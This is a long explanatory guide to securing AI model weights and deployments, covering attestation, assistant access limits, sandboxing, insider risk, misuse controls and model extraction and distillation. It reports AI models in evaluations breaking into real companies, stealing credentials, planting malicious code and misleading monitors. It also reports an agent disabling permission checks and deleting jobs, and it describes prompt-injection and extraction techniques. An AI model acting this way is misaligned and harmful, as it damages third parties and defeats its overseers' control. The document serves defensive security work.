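In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for using attestation to control model weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the hospital group wants to run the developer's model in its own server room. The developer sends the weights encrypted and keeps the key on a separate server called a key broker.

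1. The hospital's server asks the broker for a challenge, a value that it can use only once. This prevents anyone from replaying an old, valid answer.
2. The server's processor, and its graphics chip if the developer requires it, produce signed evidence. The evidence links the challenge to the fingerprint of the running software and to a temporary encryption key for this launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind them, whether the evidence is fresh, and whether the server meets the developer's conditions.
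4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this launch of the software can open it. If anything differs, the server gets no key.

The developer can withdraw access if conditions change. That stops approved software from using the model, but it can't recall a copy that someone has already extracted.

OPAQUE reports that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary process and uses a placeholder key and synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. Its suite of 91 tests also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Passing all 91 tests shows that the protocol's logic works, but a developer still has to test the machines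 it plans to use.

Attestation also has limits that better testing won't remove. An attacker who has physically extracted a chip's secret key can produce valid signatures, which the broker can't distinguish from the chip's own. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, as OPAQUE acknowledges. These attacks matter most in a customer's server room, where the customer has unlimited time alone with the hardware. Attestation also identifies the approved software without showing that it is free of flaws. An approved program will pass every check even if an attacker can make it send out the weights.

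The invented developer has good reason to require confidential computing from cloud hosts, because it protects against a host's curious or bribed administrators. It is a weaker justification for giving the weights to a customer that might want to steal them.

### Limits on the hospital group's assistant

Confidential computing can also protect the hospital group's data if the host uses it to keep its own staff from reading patients' details. Otherwise, the group has to trust the host not to misuse the data it receives, as Educated Guesswork (2026) observes about hosted models in a draft on AI security policy. The group has more control over what its assistant can access and do.

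A bandwidth cap would hardly help. If each summary of a patient's record has 2,000 characters, the 4,000 summaries that the intruder saved in the earlier example total 8 megabytes, which the intruder could transfer in about a minute at 1 megabit per second. The group needs limits on which records the assistant can open, where it can send them and what it can do without approval.

**Least privilege** means giving each person or program only the access that its current task requires. The hospital's assistant should therefore pass on the login of the clerk using it, and the records system should check that login at every request. A common mistake is to give an assistant its own account with access to every record and rely on the model to restrict what each user sees. Anyone who gets around the model's restrictions can then reach every record.

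The records system should also apply the narrower limit from the referral example and release to the assistant only the record that the clerk has open. It should not let the assistant change that record, and should withdraw access when the clerk closes it.

**Sandboxing** means running a program in an isolated environment so that a mistake or attack inside it does not spread. The hospital's assistant should open each attachment in its own sandbox, because a malicious document might exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. The sandbox should hold only that document and be deleted afterwards.

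A sandbox can fail because it is misconfigured or because it contains an unknown flaw. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside testing company had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on this one layer of defence. In a separate case, OpenAI's models escaped a properly sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

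Anthropic then wrote rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Several of them suit a hospital group as well:

- The sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model.
- The access key for that connection stays outside the sandbox, where a program inside cannot steal it.
- Someone verifies these settings before every test. A hospital could do so after every software update.
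- The prompt states limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet". In the July incidents, the models had been told that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

The last rule is a useful addition to the others but cannot replace them, because a model can ignore an instruction.

**Approved outbound destinations** are the only addresses the network lets the assistant connect to. The hospital's list might contain the model's host, the records system, the booking system and the mail server. The head of IT security has to check whether each one can pass data on to somewhere else. The approved Microsoft service in the EchoLeak attack could do this, and the hospital's mail server can too, because it will deliver a message to any email address.

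**Confirmation of risky actions** addresses some of the remaining risk. The assistant prepares an action, such as sending a letter, and a person has to approve it. This works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's February report describes how its employees review commands before Claude Code, its coding agent, runs them. The review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Anthropic thinks reviewers probably stop paying attention because almost every command is harmless. Most of the tool's users had also set it to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

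People can also switch confirmation off and forget they did. ai.rud.is recounts a case from the August report in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions made the agent start further agents with their permission checks disabled, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

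The hospital group should have its AI assistant ask for confirmation rarely, and should block some actions entirely instead. If 40 clerks each handle 50 referrals a day and the assistant asks once per referral, staff will face 2,000 requests a day and will soon approve them without reading. If it asks only before sending a message or changing a booking, there may be 100 requests a day.

| What the assistant might do | Setting |
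|---|---|
| Summarise an email from outside | Allowed, in a session without access to records |
| Summarise the record that the clerk has open | Allowed, without permission to change it |
| Look up a different patient | Blocked until the clerk opens that patient's record |
| Load an image or link from an outside site | Blocked |
| Change a booking | The clerk confirms |
| Send a letter to a clinic in the group's directory | The clerk confirms |
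| Send anything to an address outside the directory | Blocked; the clerk can use the ordinary mail program |
| Change a patient's medication or allergies | Blocked |

The confirmation window should take the recipient's address and the attachments from the mail software. If the model writes the description, an attacker who controls the model can make it describe a harmless email instead of the one being sent.

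None of these limits stops an attack that makes the assistant give false information. A stranger's email could instruct the assistant to describe an urgent referral as routine, leaving a sick patient to wait for weeks. The attack leaks no records, sends no messages and requires no confirmation. The safeguard against this loss of integrity is for a clerk or nurse to read the original letter before setting its priority. The assistant's summary can still save time on the rest of the work.

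### What the controls cost

Anthropic has provided the clearest public evidence of what a developer gives up to build strong technical controls. During a programme that began in April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

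On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the initial training of its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He argues in the essay that the industry should slow down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is not satisfactory by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

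Mathur also reported, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment and related projects, and was moving more than 100 others. It had built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its secrets. It was also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which reduces the risk of supply-chain tampering but leaves Anthropic to find all the flaws in the new code itself.

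According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. No incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious, but Amodei described it as typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Other organisations that search their systems with current AI models should expect to find many issues too, and should reserve most of their budget for fixing them.

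The invented developer will lose time largely through small interruptions. Suppose each of the 60 people who can open the weight file asks for access twice a week. If each approval takes a colleague 10 minutes and the person asking waits half an hour, the company loses 20 hours of approvers' time and 60 hours of waiting every week. If most researchers can run the model but not copy the weights, requests might fall from 120 a week to 10. The total time lost would then drop to less than 7 hours a week, and approvers would have time to read each request properly.

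The hospital group can make a similar estimate. If separating email from records adds 20 seconds to each of 2,000 daily referrals, its clerks lose about 11 hours a day. That is more than one full-time job, and the manager of the assistant should expect complaints and requests for exceptions. Opening the matching record automatically when a clerk clicks on a referral would recover much of the time, as long as ordinary software finds the match and the record never enters the session that reads the email.

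## Organisational controls on staff and suppliers

Technical controls enforce decisions that people have to make. The hospital's records system can limit a clerk to certain records, but only after a manager has recorded the clerk's job. Organisational controls set who makes and checks these decisions. The controls below are in an order that suits an organisation starting from scratch. For example, it has to list what there is to access before it can grant access by role.

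| Organisational control | Technical control it supports | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner who can stop work | Monitoring and alerts | Staff notice a warning, but nobody tells the owner |
| An asset register | Network segmentation and storage restrictions | It omits a forgotten copy, a test environment or a supplier's platform |
| Access by role | Logins and permissions | People change jobs and keep their old access |
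| Vetting and insider-risk work | Two-person approval, which needs trustworthy approvers | A check at hiring cannot cover what happens years later |
| Separation of sensitive projects | Isolated computing environments | Members talk to outsiders, or the group grows until the limit means little |
| Supplier contracts | Access keys and sandboxes | Each side assumes that the other has checked a setting |
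| Training | Security keys and confirmation of risky actions | Staff know the rule but have no practical way to follow it |
| Joiner and leaver procedures | Opening and closing accounts | The account closes on time, months after the files have gone |

### An owner who can stop work

Every entry in the two organisations' risk registers has an owner. Each owner also needs the authority to stop work without first having to persuade the team whose deadline would be affected.

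On July 23, 2026, Anthropic found signs that its models might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and it stopped all such tests the same day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed models communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated this early warning, as Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic. OpenAI did not disclose until July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment.

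The hypothetical developer can set out this authority in half a page. The head of security may halt, for up to three days, any job that accesses the model weights, and only the chief executive can overrule the halt. Anyone who sees unexpected network traffic calls a duty officer instead of deciding alone whether it matters. At the hospital group, the assistant's manager may switch it off at any hour, but this is realistic only if the clerks can still process referrals by hand.

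### The asset register and access by role

An asset register records each copy of an asset, its location, its owner and who can reach it. The easiest assets to miss are those on other companies' premises. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not consider the platforms on which outside contractors write and rate answers for its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later found two failures on those platforms: a stolen access key, and eleven months of traffic that had run without its biological-weapons filters. A developer's register should therefore include every place where somebody can use the model, even places that hold no copy of the weights.

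With the register in place, managers can tie access to jobs. NBC Los Angeles reported in 2025 that Anthropic planned to introduce several clearance levels for employees and a set of permissions for each role. The two work best together, because clearance limits how sensitive the information a person sees may be, and role permissions narrow that to what the job requires. A researcher cleared for the developer's most secret methods still can't open the weight file unless the job requires it.

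Role-based access becomes outdated when people change jobs, as happened when a hospital clerk moved from admissions to the supplies office. Quarterly reviews, in which managers confirm a list of names, help less than they should because confirming everyone is the quickest way to finish. If permissions expire after 90 days without use, the person who wants to keep them has to make the effort.

### Vetting, insider risk and the Linwei Ding case

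Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and the job gave him access to confidential information about the company's AI supercomputers. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied files to a personal Google Cloud account. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites more than 1,000 from the expanded indictment of 2025. The files covered Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine.

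In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

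More than four years passed between the first upload and the sentencing, so a developer can't count on the courts to recover a secret while it still has value. The developer has to detect the copying on its own, and the case is useful for examining which controls might have detected it.

Vetting before hiring would probably have found nothing, since the uploads began three years after Ding was hired. Restricting access by role would have protected only files outside his work. Outbound controls might also have missed the uploads, because the files went to Google's own cloud service. A rule that blocks only unfamiliar addresses would allow such uploads, so it must also distinguish company accounts from personal accounts at the same address.

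Ding's outside activities gave Google more chances to catch him. Prosecutors said that he never told Google about his ties to two Chinese companies: Rongshu, which had offered him the post of chief technology officer, and Zhisuan, which he founded in 2023. A yearly declaration of outside work doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie, but the employer can check it against company records and investor material. Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his Google badge several times to make him appear to be in the office. Google could have exposed this by comparing the badge records with the location of his laptop.

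These checks would catch a more discreet thief less often. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that other cases involve similar but less blatant behaviour.

Anthropic's 2025 plans also included training on insider risk and sweeps of its offices for hidden surveillance devices. The sweeps protect against bugged meeting rooms, which matters most for research secrets short enough to overhear. They would not have stopped Ding, who copied files.

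### Separating sensitive projects

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI began limiting who could learn about its new algorithms, a practice staff called information "tenting". According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Financial Times report, people working on the model o1, then code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also in the Strawberry tent before discussing the project in a shared part of the office. OpenAI also moved much of its technology onto systems disconnected from other networks, and put some rooms behind fingerprint scanners.

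Limiting who knows a method reduces the risk of a leak because fewer people can give it away. Suppose each person who knows the method has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, by accident or deliberately. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 45% if 60 people know it and about 11% if 12 do. The 1% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which they are not, but a smaller group would still help under most assumptions.

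No public evidence shows whether tenting has prevented a theft. It relies on researchers asking every time whether a colleague is a member before discussing the work, which can be awkward. Isolated computers don't protect an idea once somebody describes it in conversation. The membership list would also help a spy, because it names the people worth approaching. The hypothetical developer could let staff look up one colleague at a time without letting them browse the whole list.

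The developer has already decided to use tents, groups of people allowed to know a secret method, for only three or four methods. Each tent should have an owner and an end date. When a rival publishes the method, the owner closes the tent, because the restrictions would otherwise continue to inconvenience its members without protecting a secret.

### Suppliers who can reach a model

In April 2026, Anthropic discovered through an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform, obtained an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, was reachable for about two of them. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached Anthropic's core networks.

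Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The exposure lasted two weeks, so a faster response would hardly have shortened it, but earlier detection would have. Anthropic would have had several chances to notice the problem without a tip if the key had worked only from the supplier's own network, expired daily and triggered an alert when someone called an unexpected model.

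Vetting was also weak. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and the suppliers, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic has since acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the suppliers. The contract has to specify the checks, and the developer has to review a sample of the results, because a clause that requires "appropriate screening" would not have kept such a person out.

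The case resembles the earlier report that outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in the same month, but the two may be separate events. SiliconANGLE (2026) traced the outsiders' access to someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, rather than to a flaw in a labelling platform. In both accounts, the weak point was a supplier's access to the model, which a register entry headed "model weights" would not cover.

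### Test environments run by another company

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got out of a supplier's environment and into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had been testing them on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, the evaluation company that built the environments, had left them connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic.

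Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on July 30:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
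- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. Casar objected that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, by which time the earliest known incident had gone undetected for about three months. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had missed in its first search because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

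Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so isolation is the first thing a contract should secure.

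On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident with a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran one exercise 122 times, and in ten of those runs models acted against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions against those targets, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious one, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve it.

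Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests them with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These include the sandbox rules described earlier and four other practices, each of which addresses a previous failure.

| What went wrong | What Anthropic now asks of evaluators |
|---|---|
| The prompt set no limits on where to look | List the permitted targets, actions and networks in every prompt |
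| Models could not reach the fictional target and looked elsewhere | Confirm beforehand that the exercise can be solved |
| Nobody was watching the runs live | Run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise |
| OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw | Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access |

When a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its task.

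Anthropic tested a set of monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled them too. An evaluator using a live monitor should therefore also watch the network traffic, which the model's explanations can't change.

The hypothetical developer should name who is responsible for each of these practices. Its contract with an evaluator should specify who verifies the isolation, who reads the network logs and how soon each side must report anything unexpected. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them, which a developer should be able to answer before the first test.

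### Training, joiners and leavers

Training is most useful where a technical control leaves a decision to a person, such as whether to approve a colleague's request for model weights. A yearly slide show is poor preparation for such decisions, but the developer can also send approvers occasional fake requests and count how many they question. Software prevents some mistakes better than training does. Anthropic, for instance, is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

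New employees should start with email and little else, and receive further access when a manager assigns them a role. Employees who change jobs should get new access the same way and lose their old permissions the day the new ones begin. Contractors need the same controls, so their supplier has to tell the organisation within a day when one of them leaves.

Closing a departing employee's accounts on the last working day is necessary but may be far too late to prevent theft. Ding's uploads to his personal account ended in May 2023, at least seven months before he left Google. In December, less than two weeks before leaving, he downloaded the files to his own computer. A review of his last 30 days of activity on Google's network could have missed the theft, while a review of the previous year would have covered the last months of uploads. The developer should therefore keep transfer logs for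 at least a year for anyone with access to weights or sensitive methods, and review them when that person resigns.

### Staff use of unapproved AI tools

For the hospital group, the most likely insider is an employee who uploads patient data to an unapproved AI tool to write a letter because no approved tool writes it well. One worker's mistake of this kind at Johns Hopkins led to the alerts mentioned earlier, which went to 3,182 patients. That figure doesn't show how many employees do the same thing or whether anyone misused the data.

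The group can estimate its exposure in a month. The head of IT security counts connections from the hospital network to well-known AI services, and the privacy officer surveys staff anonymously about what they use them for. The count misses personal phones, and people may understate their use in a survey, so actual use is probably higher than either estimate.

A ban on public chatbots is clear and easy to impose, but staff still have to do the work they were using them for. Suppose 300 employees regularly paste patient details into public chatbots. If their organisation bans the practice and blocks the sites, perhaps 200 stop and 100 continue on their phones, where the organisation can't see them. If it offers an approved tool that works equally well, perhaps only 30 keep using the public ones.

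The approved tool also attracts new users. If 600 people adopt it and each creates a tenth of the risk of someone using a public chatbot, the total risk equals that of 90 unapproved users, only slightly below the 100 under the ban. At a twentieth of the risk, the total falls to 60. These invented numbers illustrate that the case for an approved alternative depends on how much safer it is, which depends partly on how long the host keeps conversations.

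The group can also see what happens in the approved tool and limit what it stores, an advantage not counted in the arithmetic. It should offer that tool, block the others on its own network, and ban all tools only for material that none is cleared to handle. It should also promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports a mistaken upload. An employee who expects to be dismissed has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the group then loses the chance to ask the provider to delete the data.

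### Objections to vetting and secrecy

Tents can slow research because researchers work faster when they can borrow each other's methods. They also prevent people outside the tent from spotting mistakes. Keeping tents few and temporary reduces these problems but does not eliminate them.

**Foreign-born staff.** Babel mentions concern about growing xenophobia in American technology companies, which employ many skilled workers of Asian origin. The concern has a precedent in the China Initiative, which the US government ran from Donald Trump's first term until 2022. Under the initiative, prosecutors brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin, according to The Wire China.

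Birthplace is a poor way to identify people who steal files, though defenders of vetting can cite Ding's trade-secret convictions as evidence that the threat is real. Suppose 160 of the invented developer's 400 employees were born abroad and one employee is stealing files. Watching all 160 would mean suspecting at least 159 innocent people, and it would miss the thief if the thief was born locally. An alert for large transfers to personal storage might flag five people in a month, wherever they were born, and a short conversation would clear most of them.

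Foreign governments sometimes pressure employees through their relatives. An employee under such pressure is more likely to ask for help from an employer that has not already treated them as a suspect. An AI developer should therefore apply the same checks to everyone in the same role and let people appeal decisions to someone outside the security team.

**Whistleblowing.** Secrecy makes it harder to report wrongdoing, because an employee on a restricted project can't show the evidence to anyone outside it. Monitoring can also reveal who talked to a journalist or regulator. Companies reply that staff can raise concerns internally, but an internal channel is little use when the complaint is about the people who run it. Anthropic's 2025 plans included incentives for raising concerns internally.

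A written policy on reporting concerns helps. In its survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes such a policy as setting out which concerns people can report and who can report them. The developer should also name an outside recipient for reports who has clearance for every tent (a project with restricted access), and forbid the insider-risk team from using its logs to identify people who report in good faith.

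Anthropic's agreement with METR over the 2026 incidents allows employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators, which shows that confidentiality rules can include exceptions for outsiders. The agreement is narrower than a whistleblowing policy, since it covers one investigation, initially for eight weeks, by an organisation that Anthropic agreed to. Security teams also have reason to want a broader policy, because a company that frightens people out of speaking up will receive fewer tips like the one that alerted Anthropic to the contractors' stolen key.

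## Controls on misuse, including copying a model from its answers

Most access controls let in anyone with a valid account. A customer can then ask a developer's model for help attacking a bank, or save the model's answers to train a competing model. Misuse controls must distinguish that customer from thousands of others who send similar requests for honest reasons. A developer needs several of these controls because each misses cases that another can catch.

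### The chain of controls

| Control | At the developer | At the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | The terms forbid hacking, weapons work and training competing models | A staff policy forbids looking up patients without a work reason |
| Identity checks | Suspicious accounts have to prove who owns them | Staff log in with their own hospital accounts |
| Graded access | Vetted security firms face fewer blocks | Clerks and doctors can open different parts of a record |
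| Automatic blocks | Classifiers stop dangerous requests | The assistant refuses bulk requests for records |
| Review across many requests | Analysts look for patterns over weeks and across accounts | The privacy officer compares lookups with appointments |
| Account closure | The developer bans the account and others linked to it | The manager of the assistant suspends the login |
| Reporting | The developer tells the authorities and other developers | The privacy officer tells the personnel office and, where necessary, the regulator |

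Usage rules rarely stop a determined person, but they give the developer grounds to close that person's account. Identity checks then make it harder for them to return. According to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans the accounts of users who fail to do so.

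However, criminals may use an account that belongs to someone else. In one case in the report, they stole a company's AI access key from one of its software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would have confirmed only that the key's owner was a real company. The hospital group's assistant depends on a similar key, so the group should set a spending limit and an alert for unusual use.

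Volume limits work regardless of who is using the account. A booking clerk who handles 50 referrals in an eight-hour shift opens about six records an hour, and perhaps 15 in a busy hour. With a cap of 20 an hour, the intruder in the earlier example could have saved only about 200 summaries in a ten-hour night, instead of 4,000. An honest clerk would seldom reach the cap, so the group can also have the system alert the duty officer when an account reaches it.

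### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released two products that use the same weights. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders early access to the company's strongest models. Anthropic also planned a programme for selected biologists.

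| Offer | Who can use it | Cybersecurity blocks | Biology and chemistry blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The general public | On | On |
| Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing | Vetted defenders and infrastructure providers | Lifted | On |
| Biology programme | A small number of life scientists | On | Lifted |

Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check each request and can prevent the main model from answering. When a classifier detects a request that concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or that looks like part of an attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, but they still triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where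 they did.

Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a programme that pays people for finding flaws) without producing a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any question. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use one widely, so the classifiers depend on the controls that come after them.

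Graded access is most useful where the same knowledge has both medical and harmful uses. In two cases in the September report, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to work on toxins, mostly with a stated medical purpose, and the biology classifier let nearly all of it through. Anthropic had designed that classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to assess experts working on new compounds. Software can't reliably determine an expert's intent from text alone. An access programme that checks the person's identity and institution has more evidence to use, although an accredited laboratory can also do dangerous work.

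The two products differ only in the safeguards around the model. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

### Patterns that one request does not show

Some misuse looks harmless when each message is read on its own. The September report describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played many of the people. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 real users, who believed the personas were human. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and an analyst could see the deception and how the studio made money from it only by looking across accounts.

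This kind of review also produces many innocent matches. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in rival countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Experts have to sort the matches, which limits how widely a developer can search.

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to an earlier edition of the same page (Anthropic, 2026). Users appealed against 398,000 of the more recent closures, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about one in ten of those appealed and fewer than four in 1,000 of all closures. Neither figure is a reliable error rate, because people who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal and some honest users don't bother.

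Banning an account stops further help from the model but does not undo the help already given. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes how one subscriber used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The finished system ran on other models on local machines, so it kept working after the ban.

Reporting can reach people whom a ban does not. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with the fingerprints of known images. This simple method cannot recognise new images, but a classifier for new material produced about 2,000 more reports.

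### Extraction: learning a model's internals from its answers

A model's answers can also reveal facts about the model itself. Researchers call this extraction, and Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it on commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

The method relies on the last step of a language model's calculation. By then, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of *h* numbers. It multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights to get one score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. Because *h*, called the width, is much smaller than *V*, the model can produce only certain combinations of scores.

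In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5 tokens, each answer comes with five scores, but the model computes all five from only two numbers. Once an observer has two lists of scores that are not multiples of each other, they can produce every later list by adding multiples of those two. In a real model of width *h*, this takes *h* independent lists. An observer who collects more than *h* lists and counts how many are independent (the rank of the matrix they form) learns the width. The same lists reveal the final table of weights, up to a change of coordinates that the observer cannot determine.

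The researchers paid less than $20 in fees to recover this table for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole table would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers told them about the findings.

The table is only a small part of a model. If the invented developer's model has a width of 8,000 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its final table holds 1.2 billion of the model's trillion weights, or 0.12%, which is not enough to run the model. But the width is a research secret, and the developer can easily protect it by not giving customers complete lists of scores.

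### Distillation step by step

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. This copies what the teacher can do without copying any of its weights.

1. The student's developer collects tasks, such as programming problems or questions that need several steps of reasoning.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
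3. It discards bad answers. Sometimes the teacher does the grading too.
4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer one token at a time.
5. It tests the student, finds the weak spots and collects more answers there.

The fourth step uses the same training method as ordinary language modelling. For each token in the teacher's answer, the student assigns that token a probability *p*, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the penalty −ln *p*. The penalty is about 2.3 if the student assigned the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it assigned a probability of 0.9. Over millions of tokens, the student comes to produce the tokens that the teacher would have produced.

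The student's quality depends partly on how many of the teacher's answers its developer can get and how much computing power the developer has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The student does not automatically acquire the teacher's safeguards. A set of programming answers includes few of the refusals that the teacher's developer trained into the weights and none of the classifiers around the teacher.

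Distillation can be cheap. According to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's August risk report, the company considers an attack successful if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the student model on coding, hacking or biology tasks. If each transcript has 5,000 output tokens, 10,000 transcripts contain 50 million, which would cost $2,500 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million. Training the student costs extra, but its developer avoids much of the expense of working out how to produce such answers.

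### The campaigns of 2026

In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. It gave counts for five of them, but these cover different periods, so the totals are hard to compare without a daily average.

| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
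| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |
| SenseTime | No count | Not given | Not known |
| MiniMax | No count | Not given | Not known |

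The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. According to Just Security, Anthropic had reported in February more than 16 million exchanges from three laboratories, made through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The increase could come from better detection as well as more copying.

The counts overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its research tools. Even so, Xiaomi's total, the smallest of the five, was 40 times the number of transcripts Anthropic considers enough.

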